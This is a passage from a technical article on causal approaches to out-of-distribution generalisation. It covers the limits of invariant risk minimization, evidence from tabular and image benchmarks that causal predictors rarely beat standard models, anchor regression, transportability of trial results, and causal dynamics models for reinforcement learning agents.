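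IRM and risk extrapolation can give different results when environments differ only in how noisy they are. If the noise in the illness had variance 10 at one clinic and 20 at another, the causal predictor would have mean squared errors of 10 and 20. Risk extrapolation would penalise it for that difference, and invariant causal prediction would reject it because its errors have different distributions. The IRM penalty would be zero, because the best weight on exposure is 1 at both clinics.

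### Too few environments

A spurious pattern can be stable across the training environments by chance, and the more spurious features there are, the easier such a pattern is to find. Suppose two spurious features each equal a constant times the label (1 or −1) plus independent noise with variance 1. The constants are 0.9 and 0.5 in one environment, and 0.7 and 0.7 in another. Each feature's relationship to the label changes between environments, but the sum of the features has the same distribution given the label in both, because each pair of constants adds to 1.4. If the labels are balanced, a classifier that uses the sum is right 84% of the time in each environment and looks invariant. In a new environment with constants of −0.9 and −0.5, it would be right only 16% of the time.

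A third training environment whose constants had a different sum would expose the problem. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, the input is a function of stable features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and d unstable features, whose relation to the label varies by environment. If that function and the representation are linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, its solution relies on unstable features, and some predictor that uses only unstable features has a lower training risk than the best invariant one. For images and other complex data, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect d to be far larger than the number of environments.

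Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for nonlinear models is worse. They prove that a flexible network can behave like the best invariant predictor on inputs that resemble the training data, behave like an ERM model on everything else, and still come very close to the lowest possible value of the penalised IRM objective. Its accuracy is almost zero in an environment where the unstable correlations reverse. The same results hold for risk extrapolation and several related methods. These results establish that the objective allows such a predictor, but not that training would find it.

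The practical penalty adds a further weakness because it checks much less than the original constraint. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that if the final classifier must be linear, the constraint is equivalent to one on a single multiplier, like the w in the penalty. Each environment then contributes only one equation. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), Huh and Baidya study a regression with one stable feature, one spurious feature and two environments. Four predictors satisfy both equations, even though two environments should be enough for one spurious feature by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count. The four are the correct predictor, one that always predicts zero, and two that use the spurious feature. One of the last two has a lower training error than the correct predictor, so the method selects it.

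IRM can still work well when a few strong shortcuts vary clearly between environments. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions through three mechanisms: the label produced the shortcut, a confounder affected both, or the selection of examples linked them. For two of these mechanisms, the shortcut agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. When the researchers reversed the shortcut in the test data, IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate than ERM across all nine combinations of data set and mechanism. It was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data where the shortcut still worked.

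These experiments favoured IRM in two ways. The researchers knew which shortcut to vary. They also trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so the network could not develop the split behaviour in Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear result.

### Diversity and computing time

The number of environments is a crude measure of how much they reveal. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure diversity with a quantity γ, which is the size of the differences in the spurious features between environments. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the stable features. For one class of linear models, where the environments also differ in enough directions, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

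k(d − k) / (mγ²)

where d is the number of input dimensions, k is the number of stable ones and m is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed in each, so the total stays the same. Doubling γ reduces the total to a quarter. A few very different hospitals may therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

Even with enough data from diverse environments, finding the stable features may take too long. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Gu and colleagues that finding an exactly invariant set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Zhou and colleagues prove a related result about learning from samples. In their construction, one hidden combination of a few inputs predicts the target the same way in every environment, while another input is an effect of the target, and the strength of that effect varies between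 environments.

An exhaustive search can find the hidden combination from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but its running time grows exponentially. Any polynomial-time algorithm that came close to the right answer would also solve a search problem that Zhou and colleagues assume to be hard. This result holds even with only two environments.

The spurious input is easy to detect in this construction because its covariance with the target differs between environments, but the stable signal is hard to find. The result depends on the hardness assumption and concerns the worst case, so real problems may have structure that makes the search easier. Still, an invariant method's failure does not prove that the data lacked the necessary information.

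### When the label produces the input

In an anti-causal task, the input contains no causes of the target. For example, a disease damages the blood vessels in the retina, and the damage appears in a photograph. A strictly causal predictor could not use the photograph and would predict the same risk for everybody.

The mechanism that stays the same here is the one from the disease to the damage. The stable quantity is therefore P(S | Y), where S is the part of the input that spurious factors such as lighting do not affect. Wang and Veitch call a set of environments causally invariant if only the distribution of a hidden common cause, which links the spurious factors to the target, changes between them. They prove that every such problem belongs to one of three families, each with its own form of invariance:

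| Family | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Diagnosing eye disease from a photograph | The distribution of S given the target |
| Confounded descendant | Predicting disease from many medical tests, where links with patient demographics vary by hospital | The distribution of the target given S |
| Confounded outcome | Predicting whether readers will find a review helpful, where upbeat people write differently and rate more generously | The distribution of S |

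In the confounded-descendant family, S consists of the direct causes of the target, which are what invariant causal prediction and IRM look for. In the anti-causal family, Bayes' rule determines whether the same methods work:

P(y | s) = P(s | y) P(y) / P(s)

If P(s | y) and the class proportions P(y) both stay the same across environments, so does P(y | s), and S also satisfies the IRM constraint. Grunenwald and colleagues use this argument to explain why IRM worked on their film descriptions. They treat that task as anti-causal, reasoning that a film's genre shapes its description, and they had balanced the genres in every environment.

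The IRM constraint can exclude a useful symptom if the class proportions change. In the earlier flu example, IRM would treat fever as unstable if trained on both winter and summer data, because flu was rarer in summer. A model that stored how often flu causes fever could recalculate the probability of flu given fever if it were given the new proportion of flu cases.

Huh and Baidya propose a condition that suits anti-causal tasks more directly. It requires the average prediction for each label value, E[f(X) | Y = y], to be the same in every environment. In practice they require only that E[f(X)Y] be the same. For linear models, this single condition is easier to satisfy correctly than the IRM penalty, because its solutions form a flat set with no isolated false solutions when there are enough environments. But the number of environments must again exceed the number of spurious dimensions.

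Choosing the wrong form of invariance can remove useful information, and users may not know which family their data belong to. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) propose a method that measures how badly a representation violates each of the three forms and puts most weight on the form it violates least. They tested it on Colored MNIST, using the colour frequencies described earlier. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy over five runs.

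| Method | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Behnam and Wang's method | 45.2 ± 10.0 |
| ERM | 27.2 ± 11.3 |
| Risk extrapolation | 24.3 ± 12.8 |
| IRM | 21.3 ± 13.2 |
| CIRCE, which enforces the anti-causal form | 10.3 ± 0.5 |

The new method beat ERM by 18 points, but its accuracy was 45.2%, and random guessing between the two classes would give about 50%. In 90% of the test images, the colour was associated with the wrong class. At that accuracy, the network must have given the answer associated with the colour in about half of those images or more. In earlier experiments by Pezeshki and colleagues, a network given only greyscale images reached 73.0%. Behnam and Wang also chose the strength of the penalty using accuracy on the test environment, which would not be available in a real application.

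Behnam and Wang argue that IRM scored low because it enforces the wrong form of invariance. That explanation is doubtful. The environments differ in how the digits are coloured but not in the proportions of the two classes, so by the argument from Bayes' rule, the shape of the digit should satisfy the IRM constraint too. The gap between IRM and ERM is also much smaller than the variation between runs. CIRCE enforces the form that Behnam and Wang consider correct, yet its accuracy was about what a classifier would get by following colour alone, so specifying that invariance was not enough to make the network learn it.

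## Whether causal predictors do better on real data

The guarantee for causal predictors concerns the worst shift in a set, but a hospital or a bank faces whichever shift occurs. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared predictors on 16 real tasks. In every task, models that used all available features were more accurate than models that used only causes of the target, in both old and new environments.

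### Sixteen tasks with tabular data

The data are tables in which each row is usually a person and each column is a feature, such as age or occupation. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Every task has a yes-or-no target and an environment set aside for testing. In one task, models learn to predict whether people in most of the United States have a high income, and are tested on people in New England. In another, models predict unemployment and are tested on people without a high school diploma.

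Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and, for two intensive-care tasks, a doctor's advice. They used three main groups:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- Arguably causal features include all the causal ones. They also include features that affect the target but may be affected by it in return, and features that plausibly affect it.
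- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the target, and it is hard to argue the reverse.

In the diabetes task, for example, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change people's habits. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. The causal group was often very small, with 4 of the 25 features in the diabetes task and 5 of 7,491 in each intensive-care task, where the arguably causal group had 1,445.

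For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 if the task had at least two training environments. These included gradient-boosted trees, which are among the strongest methods for tabular data, and several neural networks. They tried 50 settings for each kind and chose among them by accuracy in the training environments. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

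| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy in old and new environments, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features matched or beat causal features in both, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less in the new environment with all features than with causal features | 7 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features did little more than predict the commoner label | 7 of 16 |
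| Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment | 5 of 5 |

The third row is the most surprising, because a causal predictor is supposed to lose less accuracy when conditions change, even if it is less accurate to begin with. Models using causal features lost clearly less accuracy in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and there they just predicted the more common label. It is also odd that anti-causal features helped when combined with causal ones. On their own, they did no better in old environments than always guessing the more common label, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new environments.

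Some of the sorting was probably wrong, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with single features removed or added, and with 500 random subsets of the features per task. Almost none of the subsets significantly beat the full set. The exceptions were in ASSISTments, a task of predicting whether pupils at new schools will answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy there, even though the skill is almost certainly a cause of whether a pupil answers correctly.

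### Causal methods on the same tasks

Eight of the tasks had enough training environments for invariance-based methods, including IRM and risk extrapolation. None of these methods improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. In three of these tasks, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of models given one of the causal selections. IRM may have relied on similar features, or it may have had little predictive power. Gardner and colleagues had already compared 19 methods on TableShift, including IRM, and found that none consistently beat well-tuned standard models.

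Nastl and Hardt also tried algorithms that infer causes from data. Invariant causal prediction identified at least one cause in only 1 of 6 tasks. The PC algorithm, which uses patterns of statistical independence, did so in 4 of 14, and a variant that allows for hidden confounders did so in 1 of 14. Some of the results were implausible. For example, PC returned the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more likely a result. The features these algorithms selected never gave better accuracy than the arguably causal features.

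Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these, so their findings do not contradict it. They say that proponents of causal methods now have to supply real data sets where the methods succeed. They suggest two reasons for the results. The environments may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, in which case the best predictor from all the features is the same everywhere. Causal effects may also vary from place to place. For instance, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California.

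### The reply from causal researchers

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three tasks in which the causal features had done especially badly: predicting income, public health insurance and voting. They used Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each feature's relation to the target changed between environments. That relation had changed a great deal for several features in the causal groups, including place of birth and race in the income task and age in the insurance task. It had barely changed for many features outside the causal groups.

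Since a causal mechanism should stay the same, Machlanski and colleagues infer that the sorting was wrong or that the data lacked important causes. The measurements don't prove that race or place of birth was in the wrong group, because a single cause's relation to the target can shift even if the relation between the complete set of causes and the target does not. But researchers can rarely claim to have recorded a complete set, as Machlanski and colleagues note, and no survey covers everything that affects a person's income.

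They add a small simulation with one causal feature x and several non-causal features r:

y = a x + s (b · r) + noise with variance 1

In training, s = 1. A regression on all the features beats a regression on x alone if s is still 1 in the test, but does worse if s becomes −1. Suppose x and r are independent and b · r has a variance of 2. The regression on x alone then has a mean squared error of 3 in both tests, while the regression on all the features has an error of 1 when s is 1 and 9 when s is −1.

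The simulation shows how much a reversal can harm prediction, but it is an awkward test of causal theory. As written, the equation computes y from r, which would make r a cause of y. The change in s would then be a change in y's own mechanism, which the theory rules out.

The reply defends the theorem successfully, though Nastl and Hardt had not disputed it. It also explains why the causal features did badly. They were probably an incomplete set, and the non-causal features they were compared with happened to be stable. Such features are common. The blog post *Do predictive models need to be causal?* gives the example of a good credit score, which probably predicts safe driving but doesn't make anybody a safer driver.

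However, if typical data sets omit important causes and contain many stable non-causal features, as this explanation holds, then knowing which recorded features are causes is a poor guide to which ones to use. Machlanski and colleagues accept that the lessons of causality go beyond selecting features. They also criticise the study for not checking whether features were stable before including them. But checking stability in the new environment would require data that a modeller usually lacks. Invariant causal prediction already checks stability across the training environments, and it found no causes in five of the six tasks.

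### How large a shift has to be

Machlanski and colleagues also point out that a small shift may not be enough to cancel the advantage of a predictor that uses spurious correlations. The toxin example shows how large the shift has to be. The full predictor, 0.2 X₁ + 0.8 X₂, had a mean squared error of 0.8 in training, compared with 4 for the causal predictor, which uses exposure alone. If the noise in the blood test has variance w at test time, the full predictor's error is

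0.04 × 4 + 0.64 w = 0.16 + 0.64 w

This exceeds 4 only if w is greater than 6. The noise variance was 1 in training, so ignoring the blood test is better only if that variance grows more than sixfold.

Other kinds of shift also have to be large for the causal predictor to win. When the laboratory mixed up every sample, the full predictor's error rose to 12.32. If it mixes up only a fraction q of them, the error is 0.8 (1 − q) + 12.32 q, and the causal predictor wins only if q is above about 28%. If the test instead becomes less sensitive, so that X₂ = cY + noise with c below its training value of 1, the causal predictor wins once c falls below about 0.32. If the relation reverses, so that c = −1, the full predictor's error is 23.84, about six times that of the causal predictor.

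Many of the shifts in TableShift seem to fall below such thresholds. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks where well-tuned tree models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy in the new environment, but the loss was still under five percentage points in 7 of the 15 tasks. The loss in ASSISTments was 34 points. If a causal predictor starts five points behind a model that then loses only two, it can catch up only if its own accuracy rises in the new environment.

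### Anchor regression

Ignoring the blood test is too cautious if the shift is likely to be moderate, while ordinary regression makes no allowance for any shift beyond those in the training data. Anchor regression, a method from Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, allows a choice between these extremes. It needs an anchor, which is a recorded variable that shifts the others but is not affected by them, such as the laboratory that ran the test. When the anchor is simply the environment, the method chooses the linear predictor that minimises

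E[(error − mean error in its environment)²] + γ E[(mean error in its environment)²]

where the error is the true value minus the prediction. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error. A larger γ penalises predictors that are systematically too high in one environment and too low in another. In linear models, the result has the lowest worst-case error for shifts in the same directions as those in the training data and up to √γ times as large.

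For example, suppose the toxin data come equally from two laboratories, one whose readings are 1 unit too high and one whose readings are 1 unit too low. If the blood test has weight k and exposure has weight 1 − k, the quantity to minimise is

4(1 − k)² + k² + γk²

and the best weight is k = 4/(5 + γ). The table shows the mean squared error if later laboratories are off by 1, 2 or 4 units.

| Predictor | Weight on blood test | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 4 |
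|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 8.00 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 4 | 0.44 | 1.63 | 2.22 | 4.59 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 16 | 0.19 | 2.69 | 2.80 | 3.24 |
| Causal predictor | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The causal predictor is not the best choice in any of these columns, and would be only if the errors in the readings were much larger. But γ has to be chosen in advance, and the predictor with γ = 4 does worse than the causal one if readings are off by 4 units. The method also responds only to shifts in averages, so changing γ would have no effect if the laboratories differed in precision but not in their average reading.

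In simulations modelled on this work, Nastl and Hardt also found that causal features come out best only after a strong shift.

### Results on images

Tests on images had already produced a similar result. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image data sets, and compared nine methods on it using 45,900 trained networks. One of the data sets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A network trains on three of these styles and then has to recognise objects in the fourth.

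Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested standard training (ERM) with the same modern networks and careful tuning as the competing methods. ERM's average accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 66.0% for IRM, and no method beat ERM by more than one point. Earlier papers had reported larger gains, but often against weaker versions of ERM.

One of the seven data sets is Colored MNIST, where colour is a deliberately planted shortcut. When the researchers tuned each method on held-out data from the training environments, ERM averaged 52.0% accuracy on it and IRM 51.8%. When they tuned on the test environment instead, ERM averaged 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. Some settings evidently made IRM rely less on colour, but the researchers could not identify those settings from accuracy in the training environments.

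More recent comparisons still show little difference between ERM and IRM. In October 2026, Behnam and Wang reported 62.2% accuracy for both on PACS, and differences of less than half a point on two other data sets. They reported gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points for their own method, which chooses between forms of invariance. However, they kept the main part of the network fixed, and their ERM figure for PACS is far below the 85.7% in DomainBed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ERM on PACS and 81.1% for IRM. Its best result, 87.3%, came from a network that divides the work among specialised parts and does not use a causal method.

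Some results are more favourable to causal methods. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, report that their method outperformed other leading methods on real data, both on average and in the worst environment. Nastl and Hardt call the method's results promising on wild-animal photographs and on a version of PACS with spurious correlations.

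### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

A benchmark can't reveal a causal method's advantage if the spurious correlations in the training data also hold in the test data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou et al., 2025) argues that most leading benchmarks have this problem. The evidence is a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that are more accurate in the training environments are usually more accurate in the new one too. If the better models owed their lead to a correlation that reversed in the new environment, they would do worse there. The paper derives the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and shows that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the data sets examined still had the pattern.

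Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate how a benchmark can miss a model's reliance on a spurious cue. Many of the images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. If most patients with a collapsed lung in the test set have a tube, a model could score well by detecting tubes. Testing the model on patients who have not yet been treated would reveal the problem.

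*Spawrious* (2023) had made a related criticism of existing benchmarks. In one, the test images are several years newer than the training images, which makes the task harder but does not reverse the correlations in the training data.

In TableShift, accuracy in old environments also correlates strongly with accuracy in new ones (0.81). But that figure pools 15 tasks, and some tasks are easier than others in every environment, so it is weak evidence that the better models for any one task remain better in a new environment.

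A high average can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per data set and searched the test data for subsets where models that were more accurate on the old data were less accurate. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total. In PACS, the largest subset with a clear reversal had only 250 images, or 6%.

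The researchers checked each subset on models not used to choose it, and random subsets of the same size did not show the reversal. But they selected the images to produce a negative correlation, so we can't tell from the result how often a hospital would meet such a group of patients by chance. The correlation of −0.60 means that models that are better on average tend to do worse on those images. It doesn't establish the stronger claim, quoted from one of the researchers in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best model on average could be the worst for up to 75% of new data. The study also didn't test whether a causal method would do better on the selected images.

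Causal methods can do poorly even on benchmarks that reverse a spurious correlation. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted spurious correlations in clinical data and then reversed them. Methods designed for new environments significantly outperformed ERM only when the planted correlation was extreme and ERM did worse than chance. Even then, they did poorly compared with a model trained on data without the planted correlation.

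Critics of the benchmarks are right that good results for ERM on data without reversals are little evidence of its safety where reversals occur. But testing only on data sets where ERM fails would not show how common such failures are, which also matters to anyone deciding whether to give up accuracy for protection against them. The 16 tabular tasks are better evidence of how common the failures are, although the sample is small and TableShift's designers did not choose the tasks to be representative.

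Sometimes a modeller can foresee a reversal without any benchmark or data from a new environment. Nastl and Hardt describe an early project to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, using records of patients treated in hospital. Patients with asthma had a lower risk of death in those records because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model trained on the records could therefore recommend home treatment for them, which would remove the care that had kept their risk low. Somebody who knew why the asthma patients had survived could predict this danger from how doctors would use the model.

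## How causal structure supports zero-shot and systematic generalisation

The hospital records in the pneumonia project contained no asthma patients who had stayed at home. A model that predicts how such patients would fare at home has to go beyond its data, which is a different task from staying accurate after a shift.

In the earlier flu example, a model that predicts fever from flu still works without adjustment when the season changes, while a model that predicts flu from fever has to adapt. It might do so quickly, if a few summer patients were enough to correct it. Alternatively, we could calculate the new probability of flu given fever from the summer rate of flu, before the first summer patient arrives. This is zero-shot generalisation. If the new environment combines familiar conditions in an unfamiliar way, it is also systematic generalisation.

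### Recombining separate mechanisms

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a delivery rover that learned to plan in cities with mild weather and then has to work where friction, visibility or mechanical stress is different. Their model of the rover's surroundings is a product with one factor for each variable:

T(v′ | v, a) = Πᵢ Tᵢ(vᵢ′ | a, parents of Vᵢ′)

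Here v is the current state, a is the rover's action and v′ is the next state. When one mechanism shifts, only its factor changes, so a planner can combine factors learned in different places.

Suppose four mechanisms matter: how the wheels grip, how well the camera works, how fast the battery drains and how pedestrians move. Each has three settings, such as dry, wet and icy roads for grip. That makes 3⁴ = 81 possible environments but only 4 × 3 = 12 settings to learn. Three environments that share no settings could supply all 12, and the other 78 would then need no data. With ten such mechanisms, learning 30 settings would cover 59,049 environments.

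A smaller example shows what the causal structure contributes. Suppose the camera spots an obstacle 90% of the time by day and 50% at night. When the camera spots an obstacle, the rover stops in time in 95% of cases on dry roads and 60% on ice. It never stops for an obstacle the camera misses. The table shows how often it stops in time overall.

| | Dry road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 85.5% | 54% |
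| Night | 47.5% | No data |

An additive regression would subtract 38 points for darkness and 31.5 for ice. It would fit the three known environments perfectly but predict 16% for the fourth. The causal model multiplies the two rates, because the camera has to spot the obstacle before the rover can brake for it. It correctly predicts 50% × 60% = 30%.

This works only if the mechanisms change independently. If the frost that makes the roads icy also covers the camera lens, the 50% figure learned on dry nights does not apply on icy ones.

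The inputs to each mechanism must also stay in the range where the model learned it, and recombining mechanisms can take them outside that range. At night the rover's camera might detect obstacles only two metres away, while all the data on icy roads come from daytime, when the rover had at least five metres to stop. The model has data from both night and ice, but none on stopping within two metres on ice.

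If nobody knows which settings apply, Ceriscioli and Mohan's planner assigns a probability to each possible shift and updates it after every observation. Suppose dry and icy roads are equally likely, and the rover fails to stop for an obstacle that the camera has detected. The probability of ice rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. They prove that this extra uncertainty preserves the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms rely on. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that the planner already has the causal model and a list of possible shifts.

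### Transporting an effect to a new population

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when researchers can apply an experiment's result to a population where nobody has run the experiment. They call this transportability, and their main example is applying the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York.

Suppose the trial finds that a treatment helps 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. In Los Angeles 30% of patients are older, so the treatment helps 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16% of them overall. In New York 60% are older. If each age group responds as it did in Los Angeles, the treatment will help 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%. This prediction uses New York's age mix but no data on outcomes there. In general,

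P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

where x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group, and the star marks the new population.

Demographers have reweighted rates in this way for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim added a method for deciding when doing so is valid. They take the causal graph and draw an extra arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. In this example the only extra arrow points to age. Leaving out an extra arrow into the outcome assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. The formula holds if the treatment does not affect any variable in z, and if z blocks every path from the extra arrows to the outcome once the treatment is set from outside.

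The right formula depends on why the populations differ, which the data may not reveal. Suppose neither city records age, but both record whether patients have strong language skills. In Los Angeles, 80% of older patients and 20% of younger ones do, or 38% overall. In New York, 59% do. New York might have more older patients (65%), in which case the treatment would help 23%. Or the age mix might be the same, with half of younger New Yorkers having strong language skills, in which case the treatment would still help 16%. Reweighting the trial by language skill gives 18%, which is wrong in both cases.

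A different formula applies when z is something the treatment changes. Suppose a drug lowers cholesterol in half of the trial patients who take it. Of those whose cholesterol falls, 5% later have a heart attack, compared with 10% of the other patients who take the drug, so the overall rate is 7.5%. If the drug lowers cholesterol in 80% of the people who take it in a new population, the predicted rate there is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%. This calculation assumes that the populations differ only in how cholesterol responds to the drug, and that no confounder affects both whether people take the drug and their cholesterol.

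Sometimes no formula exists for applying a trial's result to a new population. If the treatment may work differently in New York, the causal diagram has an extra arrow pointing to the outcome, and reweighting by age cannot correct for the difference. The treatment might help only 5% of younger and 15% of older New Yorkers, or 11% overall, and neither the trial nor the city's age records would show this. Records of who took the treatment in New York and how they fared could provide the missing information, unless a hidden confounder affected both treatment and outcome.

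Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a test that works for any such diagram. When a diagram fails the test, two causal models can match on all the available data but give different values for the effect. The analyst has to supply the diagram, though, and Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this takes enough background knowledge to say where the populations may differ. An analyst who thought every mechanism might differ could learn nothing about New York from the trial.

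### Agents that ignore irrelevant variables

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. Some agents also learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Most dynamics models are dense, meaning they use every variable to predict every other. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao et al., 2022) describes a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A dense model may predict the movement of one door partly from the time on the clock, and then make errors at times of day absent from its training data.

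Their method tests each possible link separately. To decide whether variable i affects variable j, it compares a prediction of j's next value that uses everything with one that leaves out i:

E[ log p(next j | action, all variables) − log p(next j | action, all variables except i) ]

The method keeps the link if the difference exceeds a threshold. One such test per pair is enough under certain assumptions, including that the data record the full state and that no variable affects another within the same time step. The method then drops variables that the agent cannot change and that do not influence anything it can change, such as the clock, but keeps an obstacle that might block a door.

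Wang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, changing the colour of an object changes the colours of others. In the other, a robot arm handles objects on a table where three irrelevant markers drift. At test time, they placed the markers or the coloured objects in positions outside the training range. Dense models lost 60% to 90% of their accuracy in some of the complex settings, while the causal model lost very little.

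This is strong evidence that the causal model ignores irrelevant variables. But the researchers changed only variables that were irrelevant to the prediction, so they tested whether the models stayed accurate after a shift, not whether they could predict new combinations. The researchers also supplied the variables, such as positions and joint angles, and the method learned only the links between them. On the robot task, it classified 90% of possible links correctly, mostly because few links exist. It found 61% of the real links and missed some that matter only occasionally, such as when an object blocks the arm. In a third task, where every object could affect every other, the correct graph was dense and the method had no advantage.

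*Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the earlier method keeps every variable the agent can control, although many tasks involve only one or a few of them. Its own method also learns which variables affect the reward, and keeps a smaller set for each task.

The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment with CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The maximum score is 500. The researchers added eight inputs to the usual four. These extra inputs carried information about the best action during training but were noise in the test. The standard agent received all 12 inputs, while the "causal" agent received only the original four.

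| Version | Standard agent: training / test | Causal agent: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pole | 416 / 15 | 500 / 500 |
| Long pole | 460 / 23 | 487 / 487 |
| Heavy pole | 490 / 14 | 346 / 347 |

The scores show how badly an agent can fail when a shortcut disappears, but not that an agent can learn which inputs to ignore, because the researchers removed the eight inputs by hand. Without those inputs, the causal agent faced the same task in training and testing, so its stable scores were almost guaranteed. In training with the heavy pole, it also scored 144 points lower than the standard agent.

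The survey's experiment on transfer between visual conditions was less successful. The design aimed to separate the content of the images from their style. An agent trained on clean images of a car-racing game scored −43.0 zero-shot when the researchers added heavy visual distractions, much worse than the −13.1 it scored after 10,000 further training steps.

### Links that depend on context, and models built from objects

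Pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked, so a single causal graph may not describe every situation. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) has an agent learn several graphs and a rule for switching between them. The agent seeks out states where it is unsure of the causal links and tests them by changing variables.

They compared methods on a version of the colour-changing task, using states absent from training. In the setting with a fork-shaped graph and two noisy variables, their method predicted 63% of outcomes correctly, while the single-graph method of Wang and colleagues and a dense network each predicted 36%. With six noisy variables, their method predicted 50% correctly, the single-graph method 42% and the dense network 22%.

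Switching between graphs seems to account for most of the improvement. An earlier method that also learns several graphs reached 58% in the first setting, and the two results differ by less than either margin of error (14 and 10 points). Like Wang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues gave the agent a ready-made list of variables.

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, propose a definition that begins with images. In their example, a robot sees a table with a red block and a blue one. The model has to find the objects in the image, list their attributes, identify relations such as one block leaning on another, and predict how an action will change them. In principle, representing objects gives a model another way to recombine what it has learned. Ten blocks form 45 pairs, but one rule for how two blocks collide could cover them all, including pairs the robot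 has never seen together.

Kori and Russo define such models and analyse what data could identify them, but they do not test one. Finding the right objects in pixels is itself difficult. Kori and Russo also specify that a prediction of what follows an action counts as a prediction about an intervention only if the actions in the data were random or the model has access to everything that affected both the choice of action and the outcome. For example, if the recordings come from an expert who pushes only blocks that look light, a model that does not represent weight may learn that pushing always works and then be wrong about a heavy block.

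### Whether causal models adapt faster

Even when zero-shot prediction is impossible, a causal model might need fewer examples to adapt. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the model with the correct causal structure adapts fastest, so speed of adaptation could reveal which structure is correct.

"A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms" compares two models of a cause A and an effect B, each with N possible values. The causal model stores P(A) and P(B | A), and the reverse model stores P(B) and P(A | B). Both fit the original data equally well. If only P(A) changes, the causal model has to relearn N − 1 numbers and the reverse model N² − 1, which is 9 and 99 when N = 10. In 10,000 simulated changes, the causal model typically adapted faster. Its advantage was largest in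 the first 10 to 20 examples, and with enough data the two models became equally accurate.

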